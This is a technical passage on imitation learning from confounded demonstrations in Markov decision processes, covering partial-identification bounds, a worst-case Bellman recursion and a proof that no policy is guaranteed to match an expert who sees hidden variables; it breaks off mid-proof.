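# Imitation from confounded demonstrations in Markov decision processes: when expert performance cannot be guaranteed

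## Imitation when the expert sees more than the learner

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by studying demonstrations, which are records of an expert acting. The expert may be a driver, a physician or another program, and need not act optimally. The learner, or imitator, gets no score for its actions, and the demonstrations usually carry no scores either. The approach suits tasks, such as driving, that people can perform but cannot easily grade by formula. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that a precise reward function for human driving is hard to write and experimenting on the road is a bad idea, but anyone can watch good drivers.

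Most imitation methods assume that the expert acted on the same information the learner has, which is often false. Suppose a driver brakes because the brake lights of the car ahead came on, but the recording shows only positions and speeds. The lights affect both the decision to brake and how well braking works out, so the recording mixes the two effects. A hidden variable that affects both an action and its outcome is called a confounder, and demonstrations influenced by one are confounded. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, asked what performance a learner can be guaranteed to reach with such demonstrations when it has to act over many steps.

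### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of acting over many steps is the Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action X_t, a reward Y_t follows, and the environment moves to a new state S_{t+1}. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that bears on the future. Two functions describe the environment. The transition distribution T(s,x,s′) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action x in state s, and the reward function R(s,x) is the average reward for that action in that state. A policy π(x|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, the expected value of

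Y_1 + γY_2 + γ²Y_3 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

An agent that knows T and R can compute an optimal policy with textbook planning algorithms. An imitator knows neither and has only a list of states with the actions the expert took in them. There are two main ways to use this list. Behavioural cloning estimates the propensity P(x|s), the frequency with which the expert takes action x in state s, and acts with those frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, and then trains a policy to do well on it.

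Cloning is the simpler of the two, but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that it tends to succeed only with a lot of data. A cloned policy that errs slightly drifts into states the expert seldom visited, where its predictions are worse, so it errs again. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this compounding by ranking whole trajectories, but requires running reinforcement learning inside a loop. Neither method solves the problem of the missing lights, because both assume that the learner has the expert's inputs.

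### Seeing an action and imposing it

Describing this problem precisely requires separating what the expert's choices reveal from what they cause. The standard tool for this is the structural causal model. It consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, which the model explains; a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Sampling the exogenous variables and applying the functions gives the observational distribution, which is what a passive observer would record.

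The intervention do(x) replaces the function that normally sets the action X with a constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The altered model's distribution is called the interventional distribution. Deploying a policy changes the model in the same way, except that the learner's policy π(x|s), rather than a constant, replaces the function the expert used. The imitator therefore learns from data generated by the original model, but its performance is measured in the altered one.

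The numbers can differ a great deal. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose stock is either full or empty and whose manager each day either orders goods or does not. A hidden operating error, present on 90% of days, flips the manager's decision and also feeds into that day's profit and the next day's stock. If the stock is empty and the manager places no order, the error must have been absent, and on such days the chance of a profit is 0.1. Now impose "no order" on every day with empty stock. The error is back at its usual 90%, and the chance of a profit is 0.82. The chance of a full stock the next day also goes from 0.1 to 0.82. The shop works exactly as before; only the mix of days behind the average has changed. (The manager is also a reminder of how little "expert" promises. With γ = 0.9 the manager's expected return is 1, while a rule that orders precisely when the stock is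 already full, absurd as it looks, earns 8.2 in this model.)

### The two-action example

Ruan and colleagues begin with about the smallest case in which copying fails, a single decision with no state. The expert sees a fair coin U come up 0 or 1 and plays X = not U. The reward is Y = X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they agree. The expert's action always differs from the coin, so the expert always earns 1.

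The imitator sees the expert's actions but not the coin U. Half of the recorded actions are 0 and half are 1, so a clone plays each with probability 0.5, independently of U. It matches the expert's action frequencies exactly, but its action differs from U only half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5, half the expert's. Other frequencies do no better. An imitator that plays 1 with probability p earns a reward when it plays 1 and U is 0, or plays 0 and U is 1, so its expected reward is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every p.

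The nominal reward R̃(x) is the average reward over the cases in which the expert chose x by its own rule. Since the expert plays 1 only when U = 0 and plays 0 only when U = 1, R̃(0) = R̃(1) = 1. R(x) is the average reward when x is imposed. Imposing x leaves the coin fair, so R(0) = R(1) = 0.5.

More data would not close this gap, and neither would recording the rewards. Consider a second model with the same coin and the same expert, in which Y equals 1 whatever the action. It generates the same demonstrations as the first, with half zeros, half ones, and a reward of 1 every time. But imposing an action in the second model gives a reward of 1. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. The two models have the same observable frequencies but different values of R, so R is not identifiable here.

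Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, tell a driving story with the same arithmetic inside it. Drones film cars on a highway, and a learner wants a policy for accelerating from the footage. The footage gives speeds and locations, Z. The human driver also watched the tail light of the car in front, L, which a camera overhead does not pick up. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let Z and U be independent fair coins, and set

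- L = Z xor U (the tail light)
- X = Z xor (not L) (the driver's action)
- Y = X xor Z xor L (the reward)

Substituting the second line into the third shows that Y is always 1. Because Z xor L equals U, the driver's action is "not U" and the reward is X xor U, as in the two-action example, with an irrelevant Z added. Z carries no information about U, so P(x|z) = 0.5 for either action, and a clone that conditions on everything in the footage still earns 0.5, even if a sharper camera records the same speeds and locations.

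Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning, which copies the conditional frequencies of the expert's actions, reproduces the expert's reward if the learner observes every input to the expert's choice and no hidden variable influences both that choice and another variable in the model. This holds even if the learner never observes a reward.

### The confounded Markov decision process

Ruan and colleagues put a hidden variable into every step of a Markov decision process. At step t the environment draws a fresh U_t, independent of all that went before, and then

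- X_t = f_X(S_t, U_t) (the expert's action)
- Y_t = f_Y(S_t, X_t, U_t) (the reward)
- S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, X_t, U_t) (the next state)

There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The imitator replaces the first line with a draw from π(x|S_t) and keeps the other two unchanged. Its demonstrations contain only states and actions. Instead of the rewards, it has a reward family, a set of functions known to contain the expert's nominal reward.

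With the functions written out, the difference between seeing and imposing comes down to weights. Imposing x in state s averages over all values of the hidden variable in their natural proportions:

T(s,x,s′) = Σ_u P(u) · 1[f_S(s,x,u) = s′]

R(s,x) = Σ_u P(u) · f_Y(s,x,u)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The nominal transition T̃(s,x,s′) and the nominal reward R̃(s,x) are the same sums with P(u) replaced by P(u|s,x), the distribution of the hidden variable among the cases in which the expert chose x in s. If the expert's rule ignores U_t, the two sets of weights coincide. If the rule depends on U_t, they generally differ, and T̃ and R̃ describe a selected sample.

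U_t can have several components, so confounding may affect only the reward function or only the transition function. Ruan and colleagues illustrate the first case with a driver who notices that the road is slippery, which the data don't record. They illustrate the second with treatment decisions in intensive care, where the records may omit the patient's socioeconomic status or the staff's experience.

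Drawing U_t afresh at every step is a substantive assumption. It keeps the demonstrations Markov, because given the current state, the history gives no information about the current U_t. A tail light that stays lit for several seconds would violate it. Other models relax this assumption or structure the hidden variable differently. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025), one hidden variable can affect the expert's choices for several successive steps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) splits the hidden variable into a part the expert observes and noise it does not. Both affect the transitions, but the reward depends only on the observed part. Theorems that assume a fresh U_t do not automatically extend to either model.

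### Causal consistency and the standard program

Causal consistency is the condition under which none of this matters. It holds when imposed and observed consequences agree in every state and for every action:

P(s′ | s, do(x)) = P(s′ | s, x) and P(y | s, do(x)) = P(y | s, x)

In particular, T = T̃ and R = R̃. An expert that chooses using only the state and a private coin flip satisfies consistency, because the coin flip affects nothing else. The pair of models for the two-action example shows that demonstrations alone cannot establish consistency, but a causal diagram of the environment sometimes can.

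To state what a learner can do under consistency, it is convenient to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a state is the discounted expected number of visits to it:

ρ_π(s) = P_π(S_1 = s) + γP_π(S_2 = s) + γ²P_π(S_3 = s) + …

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent starts in state A, moves to B with probability one half at each step, and stays in B once it arrives. Its occupancy of A is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … ≈ 1.82, and its occupancy of B is the remaining 8.18, since the total is always 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Multiplying a state's occupancy by the probability that the policy picks an action there gives the occupancy of the state-action pair, ρ_π(s,x) = π(x|s)ρ_π(s). Ho and Ermon rely on an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ_π(s,x) by its sum over the actions recovers that policy.

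Expected return is then a weighted sum. The imitator's is the sum of R(s,x)π(x|s)ρ_π(s) over all states and actions. The expert's is the sum of R̃(s,x)P(x|s)ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the expert's own occupancy. The first sum contains the imposed reward and the second the nominal one. Under consistency they are the same function, a single R factors out of the difference, and the learner can solve

ν* = min over π, max over R in the reward family, of Σ_{s,x} R(s,x) · [P(x|s)ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s)]

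The sum is the amount by which the expert outperforms the imitator. The inner maximum finds the reward function that makes this gap largest, and the outer minimum finds the policy that makes that largest gap as small as possible. If ν* is zero or less, the solution is an imitating policy, meaning that its expected return is at least the expert's under every reward function in the family.

Under consistency, the learner can always match the expert. An imitator that uses the expert's propensities, π(x|s) = P(x|s), moves through the states exactly as the expert does, because T = T̃. Then ρ_π equals ρ and every bracket is zero, so ν* ≤ 0. Whether the learner can do strictly better depends on the family of reward functions. If the family contains a constant reward, then ν* = 0, since every policy earns the same under a constant. With a narrower family, the learner may be able to beat the expert.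 If the family contains only a single known reward function, the program is ordinary planning.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If cloning attains ν* ≤ 0, the reason to solve the program another way is that cloning suffers from compounding error when data are finite. Older apprenticeship-learning algorithms solve the program for small families of reward functions, such as weighted combinations of a few hand-chosen features. The inner maximum then has a simple closed form, but a policy can match the expert on every function in the family and still fail if the true reward lies outside it.

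Ho and Ermon allow essentially any reward function and subtract a penalty that depends on the expert's data. With their choice of penalty the inner maximum turns into a classification problem, and the whole program becomes generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL:

min over π, max over D, of E_expert[log D(S,X)] + E_π[log(1 − D(S,X))]

Here D is the discriminator, usually a neural network, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. High values mean "probably the expert". (That is the convention of Ruan and colleagues; in Ho and Ermon's paper high values mean the imitator.) For a fixed policy the best discriminator is

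D(s,x) = ρ(s,x) / (ρ(s,x) + ρ_π(s,x))

as one finds by setting the derivative to zero separately for each pair. Putting this back into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a measure of distance that is zero only if they coincide. At that point D equals one half everywhere and the classifier can only guess.

The algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy in the environment and records the states and actions, takes a gradient step that makes the discriminator D better at telling these from the expert's, and takes a reinforcement learning step that lowers log(1 − D), which pushes the policy towards state-action pairs that resemble the expert's. A cap on how far the policy may move in one step keeps noisy gradients from making it much worse. Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid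 that has to walk, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL reached the expert's level with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. The experts in these tests were themselves trained policies that acted on the same state the learner would see, so the tests don't show how GAIL performs when the expert sees variables hidden from the learner.

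In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that every method without a causal correction failed to learn meaningful behaviour in their confounded environments. On long tasks, their causal versions of two newer algorithms, soft Q imitation learning and inverse soft-Q learning, clearly outperformed the causal version of GAIL, so GAIL is no longer the strongest base to build on.

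The two-action example shows that this failure can go undetected. GAIL would learn to play each action half the time. The occupancy measures would then match, the discriminator would output one half, and the objective would be minimized. The standard program would give a gap of zero, although the true gap would be 0.5.

### Four cases

Consistency has two parts, one about transitions and one about rewards, and either can fail alone. Ruan and colleagues divide the problem by which part fails. They propose two modified versions of GAIL, called CAIL-R and CAIL-T, which optimise against the worst case that the demonstrations do not rule out.

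| | Rewards identifiable | Rewards not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Transitions identifiable** | Standard methods such as GAIL | CAIL-R |
| **Transitions not identifiable** | CAIL-T | No policy has a guarantee |

The column headings are easy to misread, because the learner never sees rewards in any of the four cells, so in one sense the reward function is always unidentifiable. This is a long-standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Bareinboim and colleagues state formally that no policy's expected reward is identifiable if the reward function is unknown, and their example involves no confounding. A driver chooses X = 1 with probability 0.9, the outcome Y equals X, and the reward is αY for some unknown α. A policy that chooses X = 1 with probability p has expected reward αp, which could be anything.

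This ambiguity does not prevent imitation. The driver and a clone both earn 0.9α, so the clone matches the driver for every α, including negative values. The same unknown reward function applies to both, so matching the driver's behaviour also matches the driver's return. "Rewards identifiable" in the table means only that the imposed reward equals the nominal reward, whatever the nominal reward may be. Confounding breaks that equality. The expert then collects R̃ and the imitator collects R, so they earn different amounts for the same action in the same state, and matching frequencies no longer guarantees equal returns. Recording the rewards would determine α in the driver's case, but in the two-action example every recorded reward would be 1.

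## What confounded demonstrations still reveal about transitions and rewards

In the coin example, the imposed reward could be 0.5 or 1, but it cannot be below 0.5 in any model where the expert earns 1 every time. Data and assumptions that don't determine a quantity may still confine it to a range. Partial identification means working out that range, which takes a few lines of arithmetic for confounded demonstrations.

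### Splitting the visits to a state

Take a state s and an action x. On a share P(x|s) of the visits to s, the hidden variable has a value at which the expert chooses x anyway. Imposing x on those visits changes nothing, so the average reward there is the nominal reward R̃(s,x). On the other visits the expert would choose something else, and imposing x overrides that choice. The demonstrations contain what followed the expert's own choice on those visits, never what would have followed x. If m stands for the unknown average reward of x on them, then

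R(s,x) = P(x|s) · R̃(s,x) + (1 − P(x|s)) · m

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so m does too. Setting m to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range:

P(x|s) · R̃(s,x) ≤ R(s,x) ≤ P(x|s) · R̃(s,x) + 1 − P(x|s)

The chance of reaching a given next state s′ splits the same way, with an unknown probability in place of m:

P(x|s) · T̃(s,x,s′) ≤ T(s,x,s′) ≤ P(x|s) · T̃(s,x,s′) + 1 − P(x|s)

Ruan and colleagues use both ranges. The lower end of the transition range is the fraction of visits to s on which the expert took x and landed in s′, which the learner can count. For the reward, the learner has to compute a separate range for each candidate R̃ in its reward family.

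The argument goes back to the economist Charles Manski's working paper *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989), published as a journal article in 1990. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), he applies the same split to surveys in which some people decline to report their income. Respondents' answers determine one part of the average, and the rest could be anything the scale allows. If the scale has no limits, a small group of non-respondents can move the average by any amount, so the data alone cannot bound it. The reward range therefore needs the assumption that rewards stay between 0 and 1, while the transition range needs no such assumption.

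Manski also says that such a simple result took so long to appear partly because social scientists were fixated on pinning quantities down to a single value and assumed that bounds would be uninformative. His bounds have since become the usual starting point. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) still begins from them, and trains one neural network on synthetic causal models to avoid deriving new bounds for each problem.

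### What the width means

Both ranges have width 1 − P(x|s), the share of visits to s on which the expert takes an action other than x. Suppose that in some state a driver brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time, and the two actions look equally good in the demonstrations.

| | Brake | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nominal reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Possible imposed reward | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
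| Nominal chance of a clear road next | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Possible imposed chance | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.07 to 0.97 |

The demonstrations narrow the range fairly well for braking but hardly at all for accelerating. If the expert never takes an action, its range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For the shop manager's "no order" with empty stock, the propensity and the nominal chance of a profit are both 0.1, so the chance of a profit if that action is imposed can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.91. The true value is 0.82.

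More demonstrations give more precise estimates of the ends of a range but do not narrow the range. Manski calls the imprecision a statistical problem and the width of the range an identification problem. The statistical problem is mild here even for rare actions, because the lower ends are frequencies among all visits to s and require no division by a small count.

The ranges also can't all be narrow. With k actions the propensities sum to 1, so the widths sum to k − 1. With ten actions, the average width is 0.9 however the expert behaves. The reward ranges of two actions in the same state also always overlap. The lower end for x is at most P(x|s), and the upper end for another action x′ is at least 1 − P(x′|s). Since the two propensities add up to at most 1, the lower end for x can't exceed the upper end for x′. So the learner can never establish from the demonstrations alone that one action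 has a higher imposed reward than another, even if it records every reward the expert receives.

The nominal values also always lie within their ranges, because m may equal R̃(s,x). Demonstrations can therefore neither establish nor refute causal consistency.

### A model with the worst of both

To guarantee a policy's performance, a learner has to consider how badly the policy could do in any compatible model, meaning any model that satisfies the assumptions and generates the same demonstrations. If the learner uses the lower end of every reward and transition range, the resulting bound could be needlessly pessimistic, because the lowest reward and the least favourable transition might occur only in different models. The lower ends of the transition ranges also do not form a probability distribution.

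The second problem is easy to fix. Suppose P(x|s) = 0.6 and the nominal chances of three next states are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lower ends are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, which sum to 0.6. The missing 0.4 has to go somewhere, and the demonstrations leave open where. In general the possible transition distributions are exactly

T(s,x,·) = P(x|s) · T̃(s,x,·) + (1 − P(x|s)) · q

where q is any distribution over next states. For a learner that expects the worst, q puts everything on the state with the least future reward. Ruan and colleagues do this in the algorithm that finds their worst case, which gives every other state its lower end and the worst state whatever is left. They illustrate it with two next states worth 0.8 and 0.2. If the expert takes the action 60% of the time and the nominal split is even, the better state gets 0.3 and the worse one 0.7. The expected value of the next state is then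 0.38, against 0.5 under the nominal transitions.

To settle whether low rewards and bad transitions can occur together, it is enough to build one model in which they do. Let the hidden variable U_t be a set of cards, one for each state. The card for state s lists an action, a reward and a next state, drawn together with the frequencies with which the expert's process produces them in s. The environment deals a fresh set at every step. Fix some state s*, and let the model run by these rules:

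- The expert reads the card for the current state and takes the action on it.
- If the action taken matches the card, the reward and the next state are the ones on the card.
- If it does not match, the reward is 0 and the next state is s*.

The expert's action always matches, so the third rule never applies during the demonstrations. Each step draws a fresh card for the current state, so actions, rewards, next states and whole trajectories occur with the same frequencies as in the true model. Even a learner that recorded the rewards could not use the demonstrations to distinguish the two models.

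Now impose x in state s. The card agrees with probability P(x|s), and then the reward averages R̃(s,x) and the next state follows T̃(s,x,·). With probability 1 − P(x|s) the card disagrees, and the third rule applies. Hence

R(s,x) = P(x|s) · R̃(s,x)

T(s,x,s′) = P(x|s) · T̃(s,x,s′) + (1 − P(x|s)) · 1[s′ = s*]

One compatible model has both the worst rewards and the worst transitions. In that model, the reward for every state and action is at the lower end of its range, and so is the chance of reaching any state other than s*.

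### The worst-case Bellman recursion

The value V(s) of a state under a policy π is the expected return from that state onwards. In any Markov decision process it satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next:

V(s) = Σ_x π(x|s) · [R(s,x) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,x,s′)V(s′)]

Substituting the R and T of the card model, with s* as the state of lowest value, gives the worst-case recursion:

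V(s) = Σ_x π(x|s) · { P(x|s) · [R̃(s,x) + γ Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′)] + (1 − P(x|s)) · [0 + γ min_{s′} V(s′)] }

The first square bracket is the nominal backup, which a learner would compute if it assumed the demonstrations were unconfounded. The second is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst state. Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive an equivalent recursion for rewards between any two limits a and b, with a in place of the 0. They also give a matching upper bound, which uses b and the best state.

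The equation is circular, because the worst state and the values depend on each other, but it still has a single solution. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side to both leaves them differing by at most γd, so applying it repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess. The worst state in that solution serves as s* in the card model. Since the card model is compatible with the demonstrations, the policy really could do this badly. It could not do worse, because in any other compatible model the expected reward plus discounted future value is at least as high for every state and action, whatever values one plugs in, and so the policy's true values are at least as high too. Zhang and Bareinboim call the bounds sharp, meaning that only further assumptions can improve them.

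A small example shows how fast the pessimism builds up. A car is either on the road or in a ditch. On the road the expert steers gently 90% of the time and sharply 10% of the time, and in the demonstrations both actions earn 1 and keep the car on the road. Some demonstrations begin in the ditch, where every reward is 0 and nothing gets the car out. With γ = 0.9 the expert earns 10 from the road. The worst-case value of always steering gently solves

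V = 0.9 · (1 + 0.9V) + 0.1 · 0

so V ≈ 4.74. The expert would have steered gently nine times out of ten, and the remaining tenth costs more than half the return. Most of the loss comes from the ditch, since losing a single reward is cheap and losing all the later ones is not. If only the rewards were in doubt, the value would be 9.

Always steering sharply has a worst-case value of about 0.11, although nominally it is just as good. Cloning the expert gets about 3.13, less than always taking the expert's most common action, steering gently. A clone draws its action independently of the card, so it agrees with the card with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.9 for always steering gently. In general, the recursion weights the bad outcome by the probability that the policy and the expert disagree in state s, which is 1 − Σ_x π(x|s)P(x|s).

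Taking the maximum over actions, instead of averaging over π, gives the best worst-case policy. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) state this version, interpret its solution as the best return in one worst-case model, and train neural networks to approximate it. Both versions use the nominal reward, so a learner can run either one only with a known or hypothesised R̃.

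Zhang and Bareinboim tested their bounds in a grid world where the agent is pushed by a wind that only the demonstrator can sense. The bounds contained the true policy values, while standard methods for evaluating a policy from another agent's data missed them. The bounds also held when the demonstrator never took some of the actions under evaluation, a case where methods that divide by the propensity fail.

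In the same grid world, the recursion is too conservative. The agent's step and the wind together move it at most two cells, but the recursion takes min V(s′) over the whole board, so the worst case allows the agent to be blown from one corner to the other. A learner that knows which moves are physically possible can take the minimum over the reachable states only. The demonstrations don't supply that knowledge, because the card model fits them no matter how far away s* is.

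### Why each state and action has its own worst case

The third rule of the card model never applies while the expert is acting, so it could specify any reward and destination for each combination of state and action without changing the demonstrations. The set of possible environments is therefore a product over these combinations, and choosing the worst outcome for braking at a junction does not restrict the choice for accelerating there or for braking anywhere else. The recursion needs this property because it takes the worst case one state and one action at a time.

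The property depends on two assumptions. One is that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) calls a condition of this kind "memoryless unmeasured confounding", which rules out hidden variables that past actions influence. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that a learner that knew the true imposed transitions would then still face an ordinary Markov decision process.

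The assumptions also allow the hidden variable to be arbitrarily complicated. If the only thing hidden were whether the road is slippery, that single fact would determine the outcomes of both braking and accelerating, and the worst cases for the two actions might not be able to occur together. The bounds would still be valid but no longer sharp.

The Markov property is useful here too. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies Manski's bounds to sequential data without assuming it. The bounds hold under any amount of hidden confounding, but they generally cannot use the states visited after the start, so they must compare whole sequences of actions. If the expert agrees with the prescribed action 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, independently, the entire sequence matches in only 12% of cases, and the other 88% could have had any outcome under the prescribed actions. With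 the Markov property, the demonstrations are informative again from whatever state the process reaches after a mismatch.

Planning for the worst environment in a set is an established problem. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action in place of a single known one, and the aim is to do well against the least favourable choice. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, describe it as a game in which nature picks the transitions, possibly different ones at every step. They study the contamination set

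(1 − ε) · p + ε · q, for any distribution q

where p is the distribution that generated the data and ε says how far to distrust it. Putting T̃(s,x,·) for p and 1 − P(x|s) for ε gives exactly the set of transitions that confounded demonstrations allow. Nature gains nothing from changing its choice between steps, since the card model attains the worst case with fixed transitions. The set remains in use: *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the worst-case value after an observed move to s′ as (1 − ε)V(s′) + ε min V, the same mixture as in the recursion.

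In Wang and Zou's method, the designer chooses a single ε. The pessimistic term is then the same for every action, as *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out, so it does not favour any action. With confounded demonstrations, the expert's propensities determine a separate ε for each action. The pessimistic term is larger for rare actions and pushes the learner towards common ones, which is why gentle steering performed so much better than sharp steering. In both settings, at least one policy with the best worst-case value takes a single action in each state, because the right-hand side of the recursion is a weighted average over actions and the best single action does at least as well as any mixture.

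One can also write the same set as an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit and the probabilities must sum to 1. The upper limits are redundant here, because if every other state has at least its lower limit, the last one can't exceed its upper limit. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, also build an interval process from formulas that cover all compatible causal models, and solve it by pessimistic value iteration, which repeatedly applies a worst-case backup. They assume no hidden confounders, and their intervals concern what would have happened on an already observed trajectory if the agent had acted differently. Even then, they warn that very wide intervals can compound over several steps until the result is of little use, so they add assumptions about the causal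 model to narrow them. With confounded demonstrations, a limit on how strongly the hidden variable can influence the expert also narrows the intervals.

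## Why no policy is guaranteed to match the expert when both are confounded

The card model shows how badly a policy could do in an environment consistent with the demonstrations. The expert acts in the same environment, so a policy is guaranteed to match the expert only if it earns at least as much as the expert in every model consistent with the demonstrations. Ruan and colleagues prove that no policy meets this condition when a hidden variable may distort both the rewards and the transitions.

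### One model for all policies

Their Theorem 1 starts from a strictly positive distribution of demonstrations, meaning that every combination of states, actions and rewards has some chance of occurring. For any such distribution there is a compatible model, M̂, in which

V_π(s) < V(s) for every policy π and every state s

Here V_π(s) is the imitator's expected return from state s in M̂, and V(s) is the expert's. The expert's return is the same in every model that generates these states, actions and rewards, but the imitator's return depends on which of those models is true.

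By Theorem 1, there is a single model M̂ in which no policy π(x|s) matches the expert. This is a stronger result than showing that each policy fails in some model of its own. Suppose that action 0 is rewarded in one compatible model and action 1 in another. Neither action is safe, but a learner that found out which model was true could choose accordingly. In M̂, even a designer who knew the model exactly could not write a policy that matches the expert, because the expert sees U_t before acting and the policy does not.

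An example adapted from Zhang and colleagues separates the two kinds of ignorance. Let U be a fair coin and let the expert play X = U. An intermediate variable W copies X with a 1% chance of error, and the reward Y is 1 if W equals U and 0 otherwise. The expert earns 0.99 on average. The action influences the reward only through W, so a learner that knows this and has records of X, W and Y can work out that every policy that doesn't observe U earns 0.5 on average. The imitator therefore gets about half of what the expert gets, even though there is no uncertainty about the effects of actions.

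Theorem 1 is also stronger than the earlier impossibility results of Zhang and colleagues because it holds for every positive distribution of demonstrations. They start from a causal diagram and call the expert's reward imitable if some policy, computed from the data, reproduces its distribution in every model that fits the diagram. A single model where imitation fails makes the reward non-imitable, but that model may generate quite different demonstrations from those the learner has. The observed frequencies can therefore still make imitation possible, and Zhang and colleagues develop a method that uses them. In a confounded Markov decision process, these frequencies can't help, because any positive distribution can come from a model where imitation fails.

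### A single decision

Most of the argument is already present when only one decision remains. Define

c(s,x) = P(x|s) · R̃(s,x)

The quantity c(s,x) is the part of the expert's average reward in state s that comes from action x, so summing over actions gives Σ_x c(s,x) = E[Y|s].

The same number is the lower end of the range for the imposed reward, and in the card model the imposed reward takes exactly this value. The two sides therefore earn

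expert: Σ_x c(s,x)

imitator: Σ_x π(x|s) · c(s,x)

Both sums have the same terms. The expert collects each term in full, while the imitator gets a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest term. If at least two terms are positive, the total exceeds the largest term, and the imitator falls short. All the terms are positive here because the distribution is positive.

For the driver who brakes 90% of the time, the terms are 0.72 for braking and 0.08 for accelerating. The expert earns 0.80, an imitator that always brakes earns 0.72 in the worst case, and a clone earns 0.9 · 0.72 + 0.1 · 0.08 ≈ 0.66. The expert earns both terms because it accelerates exactly when the card reads "accelerate". The imitator must choose one action, or randomize between the two, without seeing the card.

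With more actions, the loss can be much larger. If an expert uses ten actions equally often and always earns the same reward, each action accounts for a tenth of the expert's total reward, and the best imitator is guaranteed only that tenth.

### Working backwards from the last step

Ruan and colleagues extend this to many steps by backward induction. They fix a last step T, where the problem is the single decision above, so the imitator does worse than the expert in every state. They then show that if this holds at step t + 1, it must also hold at step t.

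For this they use the least favourable transitions at step t, which give the state with the lowest value, s_low, all the probability that the demonstrations leave open. Because the imitator is behind from step t + 1 onwards, replacing its later values by the expert's only flatters it. Even so, its return minus the expert's is less than the sum of two parts:

- the difference in immediate reward, which is negative by the single-decision argument
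- γ Σ_{s′} [P(s′,x|s) − P(s′|s)] · [V(s′) − V(s_low)], summed over the next states other than s_low

In the second part, the first bracket is negative because it subtracts how often the expert lands in s′ by any action from how often it takes x and lands in s′. The other bracket can't be negative, because s_low has the lowest value. The imitator therefore loses on the immediate reward and can't make up the loss through the transitions. Ruan and colleagues write this out for a policy that takes one action in each state. A policy that mixes actions does no better, because its result is an average over such cases.

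They also work through a two-step process with binary variables. In this example, the imitator's expected second reward is an average of two numbers, one for each first action, and both are below the expert's expected second reward.

The induction leaves a few details unsettled. The theorem concerns an infinite discounted sum, which has no last step to start from. As T grows, a strict inequality could weaken to "less than or equal" in the limit unless the gap stays bounded away from zero. The state with the lowest value may also depend on how many steps are left. In that case the constructed transitions change over time, whereas a confounded Markov decision process uses the same function f_S at every step. Finally, Ruan and colleagues remark that the two returns could coincide in degenerate cases where both are zero, which they consider very unlikely in practice. The positivity assumption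 rules these cases out as long as rewards above zero are possible.

### A direct proof

A shorter argument works on the infinite sum directly and avoids these problems. The expert's value function satisfies

V(s) = Σ_x P(x|s) · [R̃(s,x) + γ Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′)]

Let s* be the state where V is lowest. Since V depends only on the distribution of the demonstrations, so does s*. Let M̂ be the card model in which, whenever the imposed action disagrees with the card, the reward is 0 and the next state is s*. M̂ is a single model fixed before any policy is proposed, as the order of the quantifiers requires.

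Now imagine an imitator that imposes x once, in state s, and from the next step on receives the expert's value V. In M̂ this is worth

B(s,x) = P(x|s) · [R̃(s,x) + γ Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′)] + (1 − P(x|s)) · γV(s*)

which is the worst-case backup applied to the expert's value function. Subtracting it from V(s) cancels the term for x and leaves the terms for the other actions:

V(s) − B(s,x) = Σ_{x′≠x} P(x′|s) · { R̃(s,x′) + γ [Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x′,s′)V(s′) − V(s*)] }

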